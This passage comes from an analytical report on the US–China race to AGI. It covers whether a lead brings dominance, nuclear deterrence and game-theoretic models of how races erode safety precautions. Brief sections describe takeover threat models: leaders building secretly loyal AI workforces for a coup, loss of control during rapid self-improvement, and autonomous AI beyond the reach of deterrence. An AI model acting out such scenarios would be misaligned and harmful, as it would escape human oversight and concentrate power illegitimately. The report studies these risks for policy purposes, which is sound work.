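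The table also assumes that the lead, measured in months, stays the same when progress speeds up. If *T* and *L* both halve, their ratio does not change. Whether the lead shrinks depends on what is holding the follower back. A lag caused by unsolved research problems should shrink as AI gets better at research, provided the follower has good AI too. A lag caused by a chip shortage will shrink only as fast as the follower can build or buy chips.

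Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies similar reasoning to whole economies. If economic growth keeps accelerating after AGI, a country that starts ahead could widen its lead until it produced more than 99 percent of world output. It could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

A lead can become dominance if an economy grows faster as it gets larger. Suppose, as a simple case, that each economy's growth rate equals its size, so that output *Y* grows according to d*Y*/d*t* = *Y*². The leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1. After 0.4 units of time, the leader is at 10 and the follower at about 1.7. After 0.495 units, the leader is at 200 and the follower at about 2, so the leader produces 99 percent of the total. No real economy could follow this curve for long, because the leader's output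 would become infinite at 0.5 units.

In this example, though, the follower reaches every level of output exactly half a unit of time after the leader, so the lag never grows. The ratio between their outputs can therefore be enormous even though the lag is short. Unless the leader uses its advantage to do something lasting within that time, the follower will soon have everything the leader has now.

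The main objection to the idea that a lead could become dominance is that followers can copy the leader. Forethought finds this fairly convincing, and RAND treats it as the central disagreement about whether an early lead in AGI would last. On one view, AGI would spread as earlier technologies did, because rivals can imitate it and invest in it. On the other, AGI may differ from those technologies in ways that would let the leader stay ahead permanently.

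Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect followers to copy the leader. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. The follower can also distil the leader's models, or it might steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, whose top level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They doubt that any company could reach level four or five within a few months. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* cites the Manhattan Project, where even wartime secrecy did not stop spies from passing on critical information about the atomic bomb.

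Copying has limits too. A lab that keeps its best model for internal use gives rivals no outputs to distil, and it could use the same model to find holes in its security. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and China has far fewer of them than the US. AI might also find more efficient training methods, then use them to find even better ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could produce a large lead if the gains did not soon diminish.

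Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how large a lead would have to be. They think AI progress may be more continuous than proponents of racing tend to imagine, with no single level of capability that lets its holder dominate everyone below. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Dominance would then depend more on how far behind the rival is than on who reaches AGI first.

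### From better models to national power

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI does not automatically lead to dominance. It sets out mechanisms by which Washington or Beijing could gain or lose geopolitical power as AGI develops. The possibility of losing power is easy to overlook in a race. Bego's point about wary foreign customers suggests one way it could happen, since a country could build the best AI and still drive away the partners who would have relied on it.

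CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a collection of its experts' work, describes the American and Chinese strategies for gaining power through AI as dramatically different. CSET's *National Power After AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares a major technology to a change in the environment. States adapt well or badly depending on their population, resources and institutions, and some former weaknesses become strengths. Railways favoured countries rich in the materials for steel, and AI may favour authoritarian states that already collect data on their citizens. On this view, a state with the second-best models could gain more from AI than the state with the best ones.

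Factories and armies also take time to change, as the political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if AGI designed excellent drone swarms, somebody would still have to build the factories and settle a thousand small policy questions, and the armed forces would face thousands more decisions before using the drones in combat. Many of those decisions involve people with conflicting interests and private information, which a more capable AI cannot remove. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains would go to whichever country used AGI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, and that doing so depends more on government and society than on the AI.

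If AI models double in capability every two months but the strength of forces in the field doubles only every five years, a seven-month lead would make the leader's models about 11 times as capable as its rival's, but its forces only about 8% stronger. To dominate its rival, the leader would have to speed up its factories and armed forces as well as its research. China leads in industrial robots, so it might do that more easily than the United States, even if its models were worse.

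Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a similar argument from Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think the history of other general-purpose technologies makes it unlikely that any country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Slow progress in robotics strengthens this objection for now. The objection would weaken if AI could design and run robot factories, because production would then speed up too.

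Cyber operations could move much faster, since software needs no new factory. Fearon thinks one side could gain a great deal, at least briefly, if its AI could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications, surveillance and targeting. He does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides had strong cyber tools, he expects this would slightly favour peace, because neither could be sure its own weapons would work when needed.

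AI could also process intelligence faster and improve the aim of conventional weapons. Fearon expects this to help defenders more than attackers once several states have it, because an army has to cross open ground to take territory. Before then, the first state to use AI on the battlefield might make serious gains, though far short of world domination. It might seize land that its rival cares about less, and better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

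### Disarming a nuclear-armed rival

Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so for either to dominate the other, it would have to overcome the other's deterrent. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this by using sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. In a 2025 commentary for LawAI, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib write that if he is right, the first country with AGI would soon be the only one with nuclear weapons, and it could demand tribute from other countries or annex large parts of the world. They are unsure whether he is right about the technology. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if deterrence survives, even the leading state will face significant limits on what it can impose on a nuclear-armed adversary.

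Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence will survive advances in AI. To escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroys all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against any that remain. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If a state had to destroy 100 weapons and each attack had an independent 99 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying all of them would be only 37 percent, and any weapon left could destroy a city.

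The defender could make the task harder still by building decoys, moving its launchers at random and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to a colleague. A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable the weapons only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government that owned them.

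Missile defence has the same problem. Missiles that change course unpredictably are hard to intercept, and an attacker can add decoys cheaply. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a state from smuggling small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities or sending them into ports on underwater drones. Russia has a programme for a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

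North Korea is Fearon's best example of how little the ratio of two countries' power can matter. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States, a tiny fraction of its economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match in which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. This is also an objection to Forethought's route to dominance, because a country that produces 99 percent of world output could still lose its cities in a nuclear war.

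Fearon's argument is strong against the specific methods that people have proposed but weaker against methods nobody has thought of, which one might expect a superintelligence to find. He replies that if people may imagine any power that physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI immediately, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He makes an exception for AI that could control the minds of particular people, such as a rival's leaders, and admits that he has no answer to it.

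Fearon claims that states with well-protected nuclear forces can keep them safe, but some countermeasures take years to build. If AI went from harmless to dangerous within months, a defender would have to rely mostly on the submarines and mobile launchers it already had. Even then, the state leading in AI would need great confidence in a plan it could never rehearse. A successful disarming strike therefore seems the least likely step from a lead in AI to dominance, though fear of one might still tempt a rival into a preventive attack.

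### When a company or the AI itself comes out on top

If a country wins the race, a small group within it may end up with the power. Fearon cites *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which describes how this could happen. The leaders of an AI project, a head of state or military officials might build a workforce of AI systems that was loyal only to them, perhaps secretly, and that might also control armies of robots and drones. In the past, a would-be dictator needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. Someone who could replace them with AI systems would no longer need their cooperation.

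If a company's leaders gained control of the American or Chinese state from within, they would inherit its nuclear weapons without having to build an arsenal or defeat one. Nuclear deterrence protects a country against foreign attack but does little against a coup. The other superpower's arsenal would still deter the new rulers as it had the old government, so they would need a further advantage to rule the world.

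The rapid progress that might give one country a decisive lead also makes loss of control more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI systems improve one another very quickly, people have less time to check the systems' goals and whether they still follow instructions. A country could then build the world's most powerful AI and gain no advantage from it, because nobody would be directing it. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that because of the uncertainty about alignment, or whether AI systems will do what people intend, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

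AI Frontiers argues that superintelligence would act autonomously, whereas nuclear weapons need human operators. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by themselves, and his argument about deterrence would not easily extend to them. Nuclear retaliation deters governments because they have cities and people to protect. An AI with copies in many countries might have nothing comparable to lose, and people could not bomb its data centres without harming themselves.

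Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple payoff table to show how these doubts reduce the value of winning. Two countries that both hold back get 3 each. In the version that supporters of racing have in mind, a country that races alone gets 4, so it has reason to race even if the other holds back. Because winning may not bring dominance, they lower that 4 to 3, which makes racing against a restrained rival no better than holding back. They chose the numbers to rank the outcomes, so the table cannot prove that the value should fall by a full point, and a government that still put it at 3.5 would go on racing.

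## Why a close race leads developers to take fewer precautions

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table gives each country two options, racing or holding back. A developer that races must also decide how much time and computing power to spend on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the founding model of that decision, and later authors have extended it or changed its assumptions.

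### The founding model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

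A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capability and safety are on the same scale, so *μ* shows how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution can make up for the widest possible gap in capability if *μ* is 1, but only a tenth of that gap if *μ* is 10.

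Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, *se*, and the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. On the other side, the team's AI is now more likely by *ε* to cause a disaster if the team wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

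*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ* is at least *en*, teams take full precautions. If it is smaller, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. It chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the maximum of 1. Strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams accept more risk to improve their chances. The probability of disaster is 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if *μ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*) otherwise.

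In the public-information case, every team knows every other team's capability, and the result depends on the leader's margin *Δ* over the second team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing safety slightly below *s* − *Δ*, which would give the second team a payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at *Δ*/*e*, or at 1 if its lead is larger than *e*. Averaged over all possible leads, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *μ* is below *e*. If *μ* is larger, the probability is that expression plus (*μ* − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*).

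These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages show how much the teams lose by competing, but they are not forecasts, since nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real developers. With public information, the most capable team always wins, as it would if every team took full precautions. In the first row of the table, skipping precautions therefore leaves the winner unchanged and adds a two-in-three chance of disaster. Before they learn their capabilities, the two teams can each expect a payoff of 1/6 from this race, compared with 1/2 if both could commit to complete safety.

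### Clear leaders, close rivals and extra competitors

The public-information result is the basis for the claim that close races are dangerous. If enmity is 1, the leader's risk of disaster is 20 percent with a margin of 0.8 and 90 percent with a margin of 0.1. If enmity is 0.2, a margin of 0.1 gives a risk of 50 percent, and any margin above 0.2 allows complete safety. Two equal teams take no precautions, however mild their enmity. A team with no rivals would take full precautions, because in this model teams skimp on safety only to beat a rival.

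In this model, a bipolar world with two close rivals runs a higher risk of an AI disaster than a world with one clear leader. It covers only that risk. The model includes a parameter for how much the losers dislike the winner's success, but leaves out what the winner might do with its power.

The margin, *Δ*, is roughly the leader's head start in months divided by the months it would save by dropping every precaution. If full precautions took three months, an American lead of eight months would easily cover them. If they took two years, the same lead would give a *Δ* of one third, and with enmity at 1 the leader would run a 67 percent risk. Judging whether American labs have time to be careful therefore requires an estimate of how long adequate safety work takes, as well as an estimate of China's lag.

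More competitors usually raise the risk. In the table, going from two teams to five raises it from 50 to 80 percent without information and from 67 to 83 percent with it. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when information is private and ability matters a lot. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, their formula gives a risk of 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

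*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors add risk. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they had taken part, so they may as well try to win. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources can make the race safer, because firms put some of the extra into safety.

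Polborn (2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion with another model, in which everyone's survival is at risk if an unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Having a rival is therefore dangerous in both models, but they differ on the effect of a third or fourth competitor.

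The number of teams, *n*, is also different from the number of poles. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the race to AGI is mostly among American companies, *n* is well above two even in a bipolar world. An American lab that stopped worrying about China would still have domestic competitors to beat. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between every pair of teams, but an American lab, and especially the American government, may mind a Chinese success much more than a success by another American company.

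### How the race framing raises enmity

The race framing affects the model through enmity, a team's belief about how bad it would be to lose. A team with enmity *e* would accept a disaster risk of up to *e* to stop a rival from succeeding safely. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials may tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seems unacceptable. Tolerating that much risk corresponds to an enmity of at least 0.1.

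For two teams with public information and *μ* = 1, the probability of disaster simplifies to *e* − *e*²/3. It is about 10 percent when *e* is 0.1, 23 percent when *e* is 0.25, 42 percent when *e* is 0.5 and 67 percent when *e* is 1. The technology is the same in all four cases. If a speech or a policy paper persuades developers that a rival's victory would be catastrophic, they will take more risk even if the claim is false.

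In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give two reasons why enmity between competing states can be high. The states may already be rivals, or the technology may give its owner so much power that losing the race would be dangerous. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks in developing the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They expect even bitter rivals to take few risks in developing a new fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm.

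The race framing raises enmity by presenting China as an adversary and dominance as the result of winning. If leading in AI would not bring dominance, losing would do less harm than the framing implies, and governments would have less reason to accept a high risk of disaster.

The models' results are also most consistent on enmity. Armstrong and colleagues find that lowering it always reduces risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) overturns several other intuitions about races, but it also finds that higher enmity never makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, which would also reduce the number of teams.

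### Luck and knowledge of the rival

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability are never more reckless than informed teams, and in the table they are always safer. Whether private or public information is worse depends on the model's other parameters. Public information is dangerous when the top two teams are close in capability. Private information is dangerous only when the winner, and therefore every team, is weak, which is very unlikely when capability matters a great deal. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 10, the risk is about 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information.

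This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If two states have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂ (capability minus safety), the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time when *m* is 5 and over 99 percent of the time when *m* is 50. When *m* is 0 the race is a coin toss, and nobody gains by cutting corners. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

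Under most of the conditions that Emery-Xu and colleagues studied, races are more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small advantage is more likely to settle them. Public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races, which in their main example, with enmity at 0.9, means decisiveness (*m*) above about 6. Two states that learn they are level have a strong reason to cut corners if a small advantage settles the race, but gain little by doing so if luck plays a large part. When luck matters that much, public information can make the race safer, because a state that knows it is far behind may stop competing.

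Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, and the American programme grew rapidly and took greater risks. Their example of the danger of secrecy is the missile race. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had 40. These cases make the mechanism believable but are a weak test of it, because there is only one for each combination of information and gap between rivals, and other things changed too, including that the United States was at war by 1942.

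Where AI falls on this scale is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology extends an existing one, and low decisiveness when nobody knows which approach will work. Building a larger model with known methods looks like the first case. Competitors' beliefs are again what matter, so talk of a finish line just ahead could make developers less careful by raising their estimates of both *m* and *e*. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add risk in this way.

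The case for secrecy also weakens when rivals can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

### Reckless laggards and safety research that backfires

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter. The losing team may take none, but it never deploys its AI, so its recklessness does no direct harm. But real developers test and release systems while they are behind. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, the race became more dangerous, because each state gets less benefit from its own caution and the loser is often more reckless than the winner.

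Stafford and colleagues reach a different conclusion about close races because their model lets both sides deploy. In the model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over many periods. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The payoff is −1 for both states in a disaster, −*e* for losing and 0 for winning.

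The race is safer with a gap than with a tie if enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of success, because the laggard then waits. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds the opposite for bitter rivals when the laggard is fairly capable. The laggard then deploys its best technology before it understands the risks, because it may not get another chance. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, which lowers the risk to both sides. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is slightly behind and can win only by taking a shortcut.

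This matters for the United States and China because China is behind but capable. If enmity is high, measures that keep China a few months behind could make it more reckless, while a gap too large to close might lead it to give up. Under Armstrong and colleagues' model, any increase in the American lead would be an improvement. Which view is the better guide depends on whether China can do serious damage before it catches up, and whether waiting would give it a safer way to compete.

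In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how 338 participants behaved in such a race. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

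The experiment did not support the hypotheses registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent acted no more safely than those facing 60 percent, and players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. A later, exploratory analysis found that players more often chose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest statistical models. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. That pattern fits Stafford and colleagues' frustrated laggard, but the players risked only their own winnings, and a new experiment is needed to confirm the finding.

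Stafford and colleagues also find, surprisingly, that safety research can raise the overall risk. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster when deployed, neither state deploys it. If research brings that chance down to just under 17 percent, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage of the race, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further safety improvements then lower the overall risk, because both states are already deploying their most powerful versions.

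This is a reason not to rely on small improvements in safety, but only a weak argument against safety research. When enmity is high, states are more likely to already be deploying their riskiest technology, so better safety is more likely to help. The example also shows only the safest equilibrium for each level of risk, and real rivals may fail to coordinate on it.

### How far the assumptions hold

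Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows development. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states the same condition explicitly: competition drives alignment down to the minimum if alignment slows the growth of capability. But some safety work increases capability. Customers have little use for a model that ignores instructions, so competition gives developers a reason to make models follow them. The two papers' models apply best to precautions that only take time, such as longer testing or a delayed release.

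Another assumption is that the winner takes the whole prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of the prize from that of shared risk, where each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In its model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when they compete and would take 69 under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 4.1 percent under the rule. The prize accounts for 65 percent of that difference, averaged over the two orders in which the effects can be removed. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent, the prize accounts for 44 percent.

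Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that labs would put half their computing power into research, so the model cannot show that labs really race this hard. Copying matters in the model because it reduces what a lab gains by leading. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real followers copy late and incompletely, which leaves the leader with part of the prize.

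A single-round model also gives teams no time to learn or respond. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, but can also lead them to wait and learn from a rival's experiments. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a continuing race, developers race when the risk is low, but stopping can be rational when the risk is high enough.

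The most doubtful number in the table is probably the enmity of 1, which makes a rival's success as bad as an AI disaster. If a disaster were instead ten times as great a loss as coming second, both measured against winning, enmity would be 0.1. The risk in the two-team race with public information and *μ* = 1 would then be about 10 percent instead of 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1, for teams that would prefer disaster to a rival's victory, but do not study that case.

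In their model, fear of a shared disaster makes developers more careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, the catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares the payoffs of deploying now and waiting. A larger catastrophe therefore doesn't deter deployment, and it widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

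Tan's result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the player who comes second gets almost nothing, which is doubtful if nuclear deterrence would protect the loser. The second is that a player who waits faces the same risk of catastrophe as one who deploys, because the rival will deploy regardless. But a leader whose rival is months behind can use those months to make its own system safer before anyone else can deploy.

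## When rival states would do better to stop

Race models mostly describe how careless developers become once they are racing. Whether two states would race at all depends on what each would gain by racing while the other held back.

### Two games with different answers

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, uses building nuclear weapons as an example. Building lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

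| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A does better by 1 if it builds, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both build, and each ends up with −1. A promise to hold back would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt or a coordination game, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence has this form, and illustrate it with these payoffs:

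| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The outcome is stable if both states hold back or both race, because neither then gains by changing course alone. The difficulty is that each must judge whether the other will hold back. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that B will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

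### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that supporters of racing make. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which would require a sudden leap in capability and a way around nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational and well informed, and care most about survival. They argue that if both assumptions hold, racing is also dangerous to the state that does it.

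The first danger is war. If China believed that an American project would leave it defenceless, it might attack data centres or chip plants before the project was finished, hoping to keep the fighting limited. The United States could avoid this risk if China did not understand the stakes, but then China would not be racing either. The United States could also try to keep the project secret, but this is unlikely to work at the necessary scale. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because China could erase the American lead by stealing the research, and would have more reason to attack if it could not steal it.

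The second danger is loss of control, which very fast progress makes more likely. A decisive advantage probably requires such progress, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The third danger is a takeover from within by the few people in charge of the system, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence to bring military dominance. It is less persuasive to a government that wants AI mainly for economic growth. Katzke and Futerman also conclude too quickly that the danger creates a trust dilemma. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet claim that a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both states prefer that nobody build superintelligence. A small chance of disaster would not have that effect if the benefits were large enough.

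Their example shows why the size of the risk matters. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse that choice.

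### How much danger is enough

The August 2026 post works out where a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. Let winning be worth *W*, let a disaster cost *D*, and let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, both get 0. Building alone is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, rival states do better to stop only when the risk of disaster exceeds 50 percent. If a disaster would be nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent. The post quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI treaties, who thinks deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". That figure makes sense only if a disaster would be no worse than winning would be good.

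The harm from losing the race does not appear in the formula because neither state loses if both stop. Fear of losing still matters because it raises how confident each state must be that the other will stop too.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, get a different condition because in their model somebody always builds AGI. The first country gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. A cautious country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

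(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a trust dilemma if *c* is larger. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the cost must exceed 2. The gap between first and second place now matters, because holding back only slows AGI down and someone still comes second. Whether fear of China can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on what the two states would be agreeing to. It can if they agree to build more slowly, but not if they agree that nobody will build.

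### Four regions

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add unequal rivals. Each of two states chooses once between racing and pausing. A pause is a temporary halt for safety work, so one of them still reaches superintelligence even if both pause. The model has four main variables:

- The capability gap, *Δ*, is the leader's advantage over the laggard, with 0 for equal rivals.
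- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states and can be larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how much a given gap in capability counts.

A state that pauses has a safety level *s* of 1, and its system causes no catastrophe. A state that races has *s* = 0.85, so its system causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time if it wins. Racing also adds 0.15 to the state's capability. A state whose total advantage is *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*k*/*σ*)). The expected payoff of state *i* against state *j* is

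P(win) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*].

If two equal states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 both pause, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time, and its expected value is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 when *C* exceeds 1.59, so neither state then wants to race alone. If the other state is already racing, pausing is better only when *C* exceeds 8.86.

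When the leader has a gap of 0.3, twice the boost from racing, it wins 95 percent of the time if both states pause and 82 percent if only the laggard races. If the leader raced too, its chance of winning would return to 95 percent, but with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so it does better to pause at any value of *C*. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent, and the laggard will race unless *C* exceeds 3.93.

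The same formulas give the stable outcomes for these two gaps and for one in between:

| Gap (*Δ*) | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | *C* below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | *C* below 3.93 | Above 3.93 |

Roussel and colleagues call these four regions preemption, trust, subversion and safe harmony, in the order of the columns. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma.

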